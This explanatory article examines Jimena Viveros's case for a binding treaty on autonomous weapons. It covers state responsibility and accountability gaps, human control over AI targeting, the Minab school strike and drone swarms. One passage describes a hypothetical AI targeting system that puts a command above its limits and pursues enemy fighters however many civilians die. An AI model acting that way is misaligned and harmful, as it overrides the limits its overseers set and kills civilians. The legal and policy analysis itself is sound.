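# Jimena Viveros on autonomous weapons and the case for binding international rules

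## Who Jimena Viveros is and what the debate is about

Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez is a Mexican international lawyer who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and armed conflict. She has advised the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) on AI and argues for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems (AWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular arms. The talks produced non-binding principles in 2019, but no treaty. In August 2026 the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) again called on countries to adopt bans and restrictions, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026).

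Viveros thinks that when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, there may be nobody to hold responsible, a problem lawyers call the accountability gap. She also thinks that the people nominally in charge of AI weapons often lack real control over them, and that voluntary principles will fix neither problem. Those who disagree with her don't usually deny the danger. José Roberto Rodríguez Bustamante, an independent researcher, argues that the necessary rules already exist, but that opaque technology and long chains of actors make it hard to prove who did what. Others doubt that a treaty is achievable, including Chris Painter, a former US cyber ambassador, who said so on a panel with Viveros in December 2024, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024).

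### Career and writings

Viveros earned a law degree at the Iberoamerican University in Mexico City and a master's in public international law at Leiden. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who want limits on military robots, has the fullest profile of her, *Jimena Viveros*. It lists work at the International Criminal Court, the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the UN mission that verified the disarmament of the FARC guerrillas in Colombia. She also worked for the Lebanese Supreme Court and for non-governmental organisations in Kenya, Cambodia and Palestine.

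Palestine seems to have affected her most. In a podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *Empowerment, Ownership, & Agency* (2025), she called it her first professional "wow moment". She was about twenty, and she remembers people breaking every law she had studied, with "complete impunity". If that memory is a fair guide, she was thinking about who answers for unlawful violence well before she turned to AI.

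In Mexico she held senior posts in the security ministry and the federal tax prosecutor's office, worked at the Federal Judicial Council, and then became chief of staff and head legal adviser to Justice Loretta Ortiz at the Supreme Court. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the Supreme Court job as a past role in *Jimena Viveros*. She now runs IQuilibriumAI, a consultancy on AI, peace and security, and the HumAIne Foundation, which she described to Ula Rutkowska of Apolitical in 2025 as a non-profit for people who cannot afford the firm's fees. She also sits on OECD expert groups on AI incidents and on AI risk.

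Viveros was already writing her doctorate in 2022, at Cologne under the international lawyer Claus Kreß, on what AI and autonomous weapons mean for the law of peace and security. According to her ICRAC profile, which includes work published as late as March 2025, she was still finalizing it, so "doctoral candidate" is the safe description.

Her main texts on the subject are these:

- Viveros Álvarez's *Autonomous weapons systems* (2021), subtitled *The Accountability Conundrum*, is a 108-page book from the legal research institute of Mexico's national university, UNAM. UNAM also brought out a Spanish edition, *Sistemas de armas autónomas* (2021).
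- *The Ultimate and Perhaps the Last Paradigm Shift* (2021), from Wolters Kluwer, is about artificial intelligence.
- Viveros Álvarez's *La inteligencia artificial y la responsabilidad internacional de los Estados* (2022) asks when international law can treat what an AI system does as the act of a state, and what duties a state has before anyone deploys the system.
- *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Use of Force* (2023) appeared with Ethics Press.
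- Viveros Álvarez's *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an April 2024 article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, proposes a ban on swarms, which are groups of drones that share information and act as one.
- *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (September 2024), on the ICRC's law blog, deals with software that helps soldiers find targets.
- *Why Should the UN "Govern AI for Humanity"* (November 2024), also for Opinio Juris, is about what is at stake in UN governance of AI, and how urgent it is.
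- *The Responsible AI Guide* (March 2025), from the training company DataCamp, is a general guide.

Her later contributions are mostly spoken, including the two 2025 interviews and a November 2025 panel on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, which Carnegie Council's *Jimena Viveros* lists. Her most pointed remark on weapons came in the Apolitical interview, where she told Rutkowska that all sorts of actors were deploying AI weapons and decision support systems (software that recommends targets or actions to humans) and testing them in the field without complying with the law of war. She also complained that global discussions of AI often leave out peace and security on the grounds that national security is secret.

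### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In the drone swarm article, Viveros Álvarez defines an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as any weapon "capable of executing its critical functions" without human intervention. The critical functions are targeting, engaging and using force, and the weapon may operate in the air, at sea, on land or in space. She sorts these systems by how much human involvement they need. Her article gives no examples for these categories, but well-known weapons fit them.

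With a human *in the loop*, the system needs human input on the target and the course of action. The crew of a remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper watches a video feed, picks a target and fires. With a human *on the loop*, a person supervises the system and approves what it does. The closest familiar example is the Phalanx gun on many warships. In automatic mode, it tracks and shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it. With a human *off the loop*, which Viveros also calls full autonomy, the system selects and engages targets by itself. Israel's Harpy works roughly this way, circling over an area, searching for radar signals and diving onto their source.

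Viveros presents the three degrees as degrees of autonomy within AWS, although a weapon that waits for a human to choose the target doesn't seem autonomous. The word "capable" in her definition probably resolves this. If a navy runs the same gun by hand in the morning and on automatic in the afternoon, the gun is an AWS all day under her definition. The definition in ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* is close to hers, but it describes what the weapons do (they select targets and apply force to them without human intervention) and leaves out capability. The difference matters for a treaty because a ban on the capability would cover the gun however its owner uses it, while a rule about use would cover it only when it runs on automatic.

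The word "approves" is also imprecise. US Defense Department policy counts a supervised weapon as autonomous because it selects and engages targets on its own, though the operator can override it. The sailor beside the Phalanx does not approve each shot. If a human had to approve every attack, "on the loop" would mean almost the same as "in the loop". Much of the argument over meaningful human control, the idea that human influence over force must be real and informed, is about supervised weapons.

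### The rules such a weapon would have to obey

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, consists chiefly of the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and customary law. Three of its rules come up constantly in this debate. Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher that the enemy has parked beside a block of flats.

*Distinction* means that the army may aim at the launcher but not at the residents or their homes, and may not use a weapon that cannot distinguish between them. Under the rule of *proportionality*, even a perfectly aimed strike is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Bringing down an occupied building to destroy one broken launcher would fail that test, while a launcher firing on a city might justify a greater risk. Under the rule of *precautions*, the attackers must do what they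 feasibly can to check the target and limit the harm. They might wait until the launcher drives onto open ground, choose a smaller warhead or warn the residents, and they must call off the strike if the vehicle turns out to be a delivery lorry.

Somebody has to make each of these judgments. A human in the loop makes them about a particular launcher next to a particular building. A commander who sends an off-the-loop weapon to search a whole district makes them earlier and in general terms, without knowing which vehicle it will find or who will be nearby. The ICRC paper raises the same worry, that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike. Viveros also calls it uncertain whether AWS can follow the core principles of IHL, because AI is brittle (it fails in conditions its makers did not foresee) and has biases that make it unpredictable.

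The difficulty varies with the setting. A weapon that searches for warships on an empty stretch of ocean involves far less guesswork than one that searches for vehicles in a town. This variation is part of the appeal of the two-tier approach, which Viveros supports. Under that approach, a treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the others.

### The High-Level Advisory Body

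Viveros has sat on two bodies whose reports deal with military AI, but neither report is a statement of her own position. The first was the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, where she was co-lead for peace and security. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the body had 39 members from 33 countries and a twelve-month term from 26 October 2023.

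Viveros said the members disagreed over whether their work should cover the military at all. "We did include it in the end, but it was a struggle", she said on the December 2024 panel. She argued that the armed forces are only one user of the technology. Police, border guards, organised crime, mercenaries and terrorists can all use it too, so she prefers to speak of peace and security, and wants guidelines that apply while developers are still building the systems.

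The United Nations' final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), makes seven numbered recommendations, none of them about weapons: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a capacity network, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Viveros listed the same seven on the Carnegie Council podcast the following June.

The passage on weapons is in a separate box on security, but its wording is strong. The Advisory Body writes that, on legal and moral grounds, "kill decisions should not be automated through AI". It notes that 120 states support a new treaty and that the Secretary-General and the ICRC's president have called for negotiations to finish by 2026, and it "urges Member States to follow up on this call". It asks for clear red lines around unlawful uses, "including relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously". It also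 proposes legal and technical reviews of weapons, shared approaches to testing, and controls to keep autonomous systems away from criminal and terrorist groups.

Taken literally, that red line is broader than the ban Viveros called for on the panel three months after the report. It makes no exception for an AI weapon that could comply with IHL, while she asked for a ban only on systems that cannot. In other respects, the report proposes less than she does. She wants a central authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee the rules. The report discusses an international AI agency but does not include one in its seven recommendations, and its security box does not cover drone swarms. The wording cannot be attributed to her personally, since the report is a majority consensus and its members did not have to endorse every point.

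### The Global Commission on military AI

The second body is the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch foreign ministry launched it in 2023 at the first summit on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, and Byung-se Yun of South Korea chaired it. Viveros was more involved in producing this commission's text than the first body's. She helped run one of the commission's workstreams and sat on its five-member drafting committee.

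GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) sets out three guiding principles and five core recommendations. The principles call for compliance with international law, for a structured process of design and testing, and for training and institutions that let people exercise informed judgment. Under the second of them, engineers must build systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". The core recommendations ask states and others to:

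1. anchor military AI in ethics and existing international law, which includes spelling out unlawful uses;
2. agree "at a legally binding level" that humans keep the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons;
3. adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life;
4. set up a permanent international dialogue;
5. build a network of experts.

Neither the principles nor the core recommendations call for a treaty on autonomous weapons or a ban on any class of them. Only the nuclear item uses the words "legally binding", and its explanation allows "either national policy declarations or an international agreement", which is much weaker than the heading. Viveros asks for much more under her own name. She told the panel "We absolutely need a binding treaty" nine months earlier, when the commission was still at work.

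Viveros may have lost an argument on the drafting committee. Another member, Michael Horowitz, warned in February 2026 that UN efforts at binding rules could become disconnected from realities on the ground. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes his warning. The commission also took comments from the defence ministries of six countries, including Britain, South Korea and Singapore.

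But the commission may have left a weapons treaty to the CCW, which was already discussing one, in which case its silence is little evidence of what its members think of the idea. On the December 2024 panel, the Dutch ambassador Ernst Noorman described the subject as three nested circles, from AI in general to AI in the military to autonomous weapons. The REAIM meetings deal with the middle circle, and the CCW has its own group of government experts for the innermost one. The commission's report similarly observes that earlier initiatives dealt mostly with civilian AI or more narrowly with AWS, and neglected the wider military uses.

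The third REAIM summit met in Spain in February 2026. The summit text, which Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, takes note of the commission's report and its recommendations. China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign the joint declaration.

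## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully

In her 2022 article, written in Spanish for a UNAM law journal, Viveros argues that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap (*brecha de responsabilidad*). A machine is not a legal person, so it cannot answer for a death, even when no human took part in the decision to kill. The gap worries her most at the international level, where she thinks breaches that nobody answers for could cause enough instability to start armed conflicts.

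Suppose a private company builds a drone that searches for armoured vehicles and dives onto them. An army buys it and sends it over a road near the front, where it hits a bus and kills twenty civilians. Viveros doesn't use this example, but all of her scenarios can be applied to it.

### How a state becomes responsible

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote both conditions into a set of articles in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but many of them reflect customary law. Viveros stresses that they do not require intent, fault or even damage, unless the rule that the state broke requires it. The prohibition of genocide, for example, requires a specific intent.

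Attribution is necessary because a state is a legal abstraction that can act only through people. Soldiers are organs of the state, so what they do as soldiers counts as the state's own conduct, even when they disobey orders. Viveros cites the 1929 Caire case, in which a claims commission held Mexico responsible after two Mexican soldiers killed a French citizen who refused to give them money. The commission ruled this way because the soldiers had used their military position to do it.

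The conduct of private people counts as the state's only in special cases, chiefly where the state directs or controls them, and international courts disagree about how much control that takes. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, required "effective control" of the specific operation. In the Tadić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal required only "overall control", for which a general role in organising or planning an armed group's actions was enough. The legal analysis in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) favours the looser test for AI, on the ground that opaque algorithms make it extremely difficult to prove that a state ordered a violation.

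In the bus case, though, the choice between the two tests probably matters less than it seems, because both are meant for people outside the state's organs, and the soldier who launches the drone is part of one of those organs. The choice would matter if the army had handed the drone to an allied militia.

All these rules involve a human being. Viveros reads attribution as a causal link between what a human agent did and the state's legal or factual control over that agent, and her difficulty with AI follows from that reading.

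### Where the gap opens

A system that learns from data forms its own rules for weighing what it perceives. Its programmers do not know exactly what those rules are and cannot retrace how it reached a result, so people call it a black box. Viveros adds that the people nominally in charge change as the system moves from development to deployment to use, and that its eventual operator has to trust it blindly. Without *control humano determinante* (her term for meaningful human control), she sees no clear link between a human agent and the harm.

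She then sorts the possible cases by the amount of human control. She credits this scheme to a February 2021 lecture by Bérénice Boutin, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague.

In the easiest case, an agent of the state has genuine, direct control of the weapon. A soldier watches the drone's video, picks out the bus and steers the drone into it. The strike is the state's act, and by the logic of the Caire case it would still be the state's act even if the brigade had forbidden attacks on that road.

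Things get harder when the supervision is only formal. Say the software labels the bus an armoured carrier, and a sergeant at a screen has four seconds to press an abort button. Viveros distinguishes three possibilities here:

- Nobody had meaningful control. The sergeant was present but could not really have changed the outcome, so there is no solid basis for attribution.
- The manufacturer had the real control, because its engineers trained the software and fixed what would count as an armoured vehicle. They are not an organ of the state, and the link to the state may be too remote.
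- Decision-makers higher up had relevant indirect control. A general chose to send this drone over this road, and attribution rests on that decision.

In the most extreme case, the AI has agency of its own and no human controls it, so nobody sent the drone to the road. Lawyers could then attribute the strike to the state only if they treated the drone itself as the state's agent.

Some writers would close the gap by treating an autonomous system as a moral agent or a combatant. Viveros rejects this as a mistaken humanising of the technology, and points out that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts agreed in 2018 that responsibility must always centre on human beings. An odd consequence of her position is that a state answers for a soldier who ignores orders and shoots at a bus, as Mexico did, but when a drone strays outside its orders, no agent of the state has disobeyed, and a lawyer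 has to look for some other human act to attribute to the state.

There is usually some ground for attributing an unlawful strike to a state. All three possibilities that Viveros describes under formal supervision can be true of a single strike, although her article seems to present them as alternatives. The sergeant had four seconds, the company trained the software and the general gave the order. She does not say which fact should decide attribution, but presumably the order does, since one good ground is enough. This fits her conclusion, where she accepts a link to the state if a state organ has meaningful control, or "at least" if its decision-makers can order the deployment and set the objectives. Armies seldom use weapons without orders, so the gap in attribution looks much smaller by the end of the article than it did at the start.

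### Is the decision to deploy enough?

Boutin, who devised the scheme from the lecture, develops it in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022). She concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" as far as states are concerned, whereas Viveros finds one in the same scheme. Boutin considers an air defence system in automatic mode. The operator can abort an attack but has little time and little idea of what is happening, so the override is close to meaningless. But the people who activated the system and set its limits did contribute to the outcome, and their conduct is the state's. Viveros had probably finished her article before she could take account of Boutin's, since hers came out in the second half of 2022 and Boutin's at the end of that November.

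Others agree with Boutin about state responsibility. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, holds that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility, although it does for individual responsibility. Rodríguez Bustamante (2026), in *Responsabilidad internacional del Estado ante armas autónomas y ciberoperaciones*, observes that a military unit's conduct is on its face the state's conduct, whether or not the unit uses algorithms. He worries instead about proof, so he wants systems whose behaviour investigators can trace afterwards.

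A lack of proof could be as bad for the families on the bus as a gap in the law. They would need the drone's logs, its software history and the settings the brigade chose, all of which the army holds. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), notes that claimants often face state immunity, and that even if a case goes ahead, the design and training data may be classified. Duties to log and disclose would address the lack of proof, but a gap in the law would require new rules on who is liable.

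Viveros and Boutin disagree about whether the state must have controlled the machine's choice of target, or only the choice to use the machine. Nobody controls which ship sets off a naval mine, yet it would be strange to say that the navy that laid it had not acted. Viveros could answer that a mine does one known thing, so the officer who lays it knows what he is choosing, whereas a general who launches a learning system may not. That is a serious reply, but it concerns how predictable the weapon is and doesn't show that the general did nothing. On Boutin's account, attribution needs only human conduct that contributed to the violation, and launching the drone seems to meet that standard even if the drone then does something nobody foresaw. Boutin's argument about attribution is therefore stronger, and Viveros concedes most of it in the conclusion.

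Even if the act is the state's, a court must still find a breach. If that act is the general's decision, the court must determine whether the decision broke a rule. Proportionality and precautions depend on what the attackers expected and what they could feasibly do, so a general with good test results and no reports of civilian traffic may have complied with both. Treating the strike on the bus as the state's act, and fault as irrelevant, may not resolve the problem. Viveros herself says that fault can matter where the particular rule requires it, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake violates the rule of distinction. An act that is plainly the state's may therefore kill twenty people without any breach that a court could identify. Boutin's argument does not seem to close this version of the accountability gap.

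### Duties that apply before the strike

Viveros offers a partial remedy that addresses breach better than attribution. States have duties to act, known as positive obligations. The Geneva Conventions oblige them to ensure respect for the law of war, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons. Human rights law obliges states to prevent, investigate and punish violations. Viveros concludes that a state must supervise the companies that develop AI under its jurisdiction, through legislation, risk assessments and limits on design. If it buys a system from abroad whose development it could not monitor, it must still check that it can use the system lawfully.

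If nobody in the defence ministry tested whether the drone could distinguish a bus from an armoured carrier, the state would be responsible for its own omission, and the families would not have to show who or what selected the bus as a target.

Her precedent is the Tehran hostages case. Militants seized the American embassy in 1979, and at first they were not acting for Iran. The ICJ still held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy during that period, before the government endorsed the occupation and so made it Iran's own act. An AI system outside human control would be in roughly the same position as the militants. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because it is much harder to say what a ministry should have noticed about opaque software than about a crowd at an embassy gate.

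Viveros and her critics largely agree on these duties. Rodríguez Bustamante says that failing to test an autonomous system's reliability, or to provide a way for humans to intervene, could breach the duty of diligence. Boutin argues that a state is already in breach if it keeps developing a system after learning that the system cannot comply with the law, even if no one has been hurt yet.

Viveros says the remedy is limited because a state that took reasonable measures is not responsible for harm that happens anyway. If the ministry tested the software on thousands of images of buses, reviewed the weapon and trained the crews, and the drone still mistook a bus for a carrier at dusk, the state owes the families nothing on this ground. Much therefore depends on what counts as reasonable. If the standard is low, a legal review could do more to protect the army from liability than to protect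 people on the road from attack.

Viveros tentatively suggests that states could consider strict liability on the model of environmental law. A state would be liable for harm from a hazardous activity even if the activity was lawful and the state had been careful. Her examples fall short of strict liability. In the Pulp Mills case, between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ required Uruguay to monitor as well as regulate the operators of mills on a shared river, and Uruguay had done so. In Di Sarno v. Italy, the European Court of Human Rights required rules suited to each activity's risks. Both cases concern how careful a state must be, so a state that took enough care would not be liable. Her battlefield example is a state that deploys an autonomous weapon knowing that civilians who could be hurt are present, and that state is arguably at fault already.

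Real strict liability would cover the bus case even if testing had been flawless, so it is the only proposal in the article that would fill the remaining gap. Boutin raises it too, and says it would require new rules. Because IHL tolerates some civilian deaths in attacks on military targets, states writing those rules would have to decide whether an army pays for every civilian its autonomous weapons kill, or only for those they hit by mistake.

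### Whether any person is guilty

Even if the state pays compensation, the victims' families may want someone to stand trial. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as complementary, and the gap in responsibility is widest for individuals. Viveros's article is about states and barely covers individual responsibility.

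The main obstacle is the mental element, or what the accused meant and knew. Ramírez García de León (2021), in *Requirement of Mens Rea for War Crimes*, explains that Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or have been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A general who knows that a drone misidentifies one vehicle in five hundred knows only that it might hit a bus. Using the drone anyway could be reckless, but the drafters dropped recklessness from the article. Ramírez García de León thinks the court could still consider it where other international law allows. Masoud Zamani, in Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), similarly argues that helping to cause an attack does not make a commander or programmer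 guilty without intent, knowledge or recklessness.

In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta raises the prior question of whose act the attack is, and doubts that a strike caused by a system's failure is clearly the act of its user or commander.

Command responsibility, the doctrine under which superiors are criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, is an uncertain substitute. Mako writes in the Lieber Institute article that it hardly applies to machines, since it presupposes control over human subordinates. He later relies on it to hold commanders criminally liable if they should have known that a weapon's targeting was defective. These views are difficult to reconcile without changing the doctrine. The worst cases don't require it, because a commander who sends out a drone knowing that it attacks every large vehicle on a busy road knows what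 will happen. The people who escape criminal liability are those who were careless or unlucky.

### Unpunished mistakes in human warfare

But humans who kill civilians through carelessness or bad luck do not commit war crimes either. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a law professor in Copenhagen who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, uses this point against the whole accountability objection. A normally reliable missile can malfunction and kill civilians, and a soldier can honestly mistake a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank and attack it. Neither is a war crime, so he argues that an accountability gap should count against autonomous weapons only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers".

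Heller expects it to be smaller. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. If machines recognised targets better than soldiers do, fewer people would die from mistakes that nobody answers for. A tired soldier with binoculars might also have mistaken the bus for a carrier, and probably nobody would have gone to prison.

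Heller (2025) accepts that the argument depends on how well the machines perform. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he puts the burden on the state to show, for each kind of combat situation, that the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons could meet that standard soon in the air and at sea, but that for close fighting in dense cities they may take decades to meet it, or never do so.

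Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, acknowledges that an accountability gap already exists but denies that anyone has to accept it. The gap persists partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to pursue other cases. AI adds more people to a chain along which blame already shifts. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how this happens in an ordinary air strike: the targeting officer blames the commander for demanding an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone can believe that the fault lies elsewhere.

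Bo also objects to counting human errors and machine errors separately. The mistake about the bus could have begun with the workers who labelled the training images, continued through the engineers' choices and ended with the sergeant's four-second decision. She fears that courts will blame whoever was nearest, and notes that in aviation, pilots were still blamed after control moved to automated systems. Bo expects war crimes law to shift towards failures of supervision and foreseeable risks, which would extend responsibility further up the chain than the sergeant.

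In his 2025 answer, Heller defends the comparison between humans and machines, but accountability is not one of the five topics he covers, so he does not address Bo's claim that the gap is avoidable. His comparison does weaken any case for a ban that relies on criminal law alone. It is less effective against Viveros, whose main concern is the state. When a human soldier mistakes a bus for a tank, there may be nobody to convict, but nobody doubts that the state acted. If an autonomous weapon hits the bus, a government could try to deny that the state acted, and the denial would fail only if courts accept that choosing to use the weapon was enough to make the attack an act of the state.

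## Whether humans can keep control of AI targeting and drone swarms

In a September 2024 article for the ICRC's law blog, Viveros Álvarez opposes relying on AI decision support systems to find, select and attack targets. These systems draw their recommendations from satellite images, intercepted messages, social media posts and other data. A soldier approves every strike, but she thinks this approval can be close to worthless. It does seem to avoid the trouble with attribution, since it makes the strike plainly an act of the state.

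### How the software can fail

Several of the failures she describes begin with training data. If the data lack variety, the software may single out members of one ethnic group or treat every civilian man as a combatant. As an example of brittleness, she describes an enemy unlawfully using one school bus or ambulance, which leads the system to treat all school buses and ambulances as targets. That sounds more like overgeneralizing than failing on unfamiliar data, but it would be just as deadly. The software may also hallucinate, or detect an object or pattern that isn't there, and recommend an attack on civilians as a result.

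Viveros uses "misalignment" to mean that a system puts a command above the values or limits that should restrain it. For example, it might pursue the goal of eliminating enemy fighters however many civilians would die. She also worries about synthetic data, which computers generate to imitate real data. Developers increasingly train new models on data that older models produced, which she calls a black box within a black box because nobody knows what the older models passed on.

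The article describes a hypothetical case in which such errors could kill people. An army trains a system to find people who collaborate with known enemy commanders, using surveillance, photographs, intercepted messages and records of where people go. The system recommends bombing a building where its suspects live. But the link may be only that someone went to the same school as a commander, or the system may have generated a link that doesn't exist.

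Viveros identifies these risks through reasoning, without giving error rates or analysing an actual strike. She writes that AI systems "will never be perfect", but human analysts won't be either, so her list of risks cannot settle whether AI makes targeting worse. Her argument about the people who are supposed to catch the errors is stronger.

### Reducing control to a button

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it. Viveros expects it to be strong in war, because soldiers under time pressure prefer acting to waiting and don't check the output thoroughly. AI also allows what she calls "mass production targeting". As recommendations arrive faster, people have less time to review each one, until human control amounts to pressing a button. She concludes that using AI in targeting decisions could affect far more lives than autonomous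 weapons could, especially in cities.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that an autonomous weapon operates only during a mission, whereas decision support can also shape the target lists and the choice of weapon beforehand. But they point out that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack at once, while a bad recommendation does harm only if a human acts on it. A human check could therefore save many lives, provided that the person properly examines the recommendation.

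The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a person who attacks solely on the basis of software output a "human rubber stamp". To avoid becoming one, whoever decides must consider all the information reasonably available, not just the software's output. Viveros demands "effective human judgment" before and throughout every operation, but doesn't say how to recognise it. Elsewhere in the article she says that preserving human judgment is currently very difficult, "if not unattainable". If it is unattainable, her demand amounts to a ban on AI in targeting. The ICRC's standard is more useful because investigators can apply it to a particular strike.

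### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest test so far. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven merges radar, satellite and drone data into one picture. A commander can then pick a target and the means to attack it by clicking on a screen, which is close to a literal version of Viveros's button.

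US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. This rate is not a measure of how long anyone spent on a target, since many officers work in parallel and can prepare lists well in advance. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what the system gives them. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, similarly think that Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

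On scale, then, the evidence favours Viveros. Choussat (2026) reports that most small attack drones in Ukraine, by contrast, still have human pilots. This shows how widely armies use each technology, but not which would kill more civilians if they used both equally.

One target on the first day was a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count, and other counts are higher. The building had been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base until some time between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as military, and officers reportedly took their coordinates from that listing without checking it against current images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports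 that an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database.

The data were old, which is enough to explain this mistake without hallucination or misalignment. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map, so planners could make this kind of mistake long before Maven.

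Even so, Minab supports Viveros's worry that human control may be only nominal. An officer who met the ICRC's standard would have looked at a recent image and seen a playground. Just Security suggests that AI may have made the old listing seem more reliable than it was. That would be automation bias, but the evidence for it isn't public. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors.

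Viveros also complains that armies avoid accountability by saying they believed the system was reliable. That excuse would probably defeat a war crimes charge over Minab, because such a charge requires intent. According to Just Security, a court-martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic, because negligence is enough under American military law.

### Greater precision and more strikes

The ICRC does not share her hostility to the tools themselves and says that well-designed systems may help armies reduce civilian harm. Software could track where civilians are and warn nearby forces, recognise protective emblems, or help planners choose the weapon that would do the least damage around a target. Some targeting experts hope that more automated checks, such as a comparison with Google Maps, would flag errors like the one at Minab for a human to examine.

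The military has moved in that direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, so that it can flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is in civilian use. Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself. Lewis adds that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

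There is little evidence that AI makes targeting more precise. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier, so Maven may have improved, and they don't measure how accurate analysts are when they use it.

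In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm. The number of strikes that Maven aided is secret, so outsiders cannot separate its effect from other changes in the campaign. Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, during the raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, though detection alone could not establish who was inside, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew the right arm off a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim.

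Viveros argues that even a low error rate would leave thousands of civilians at risk when a system produces targets so quickly. This is the best argument in her article. If analysts select 100 targets in a month and get ten wrong, software that halves the error rate but selects 2,000 targets will get 100 wrong. A supporter could reply that an army without precise targets might bomb whole districts. Armies have often done that, so the benefit of AI depends on whether they use the time it saves to check their targets or to attack more of them.

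Armies currently seem to prefer attacking more targets. Feldstein says that they deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and by July the American commander in the region had reportedly warned that the target list in Iran was mostly exhausted. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). To show that its reviewers do have control, an army could record how long they take and how often they refuse a recommendation.

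### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

A large enough swarm of armed drones may have too many targets for anyone even to press a button for each. In her April 2024 article for Opinio Juris, Viveros Álvarez argues that such swarms are weapons of mass destruction (WMD). She bases this on a 1977 UN General Assembly resolution, which applies the term to atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and to any future weapons with comparable destructive effect. A swarm can grow to thousands of drones. She says that once it can do as much damage as the older weapons, it belongs in the same category, whatever munitions it carries.

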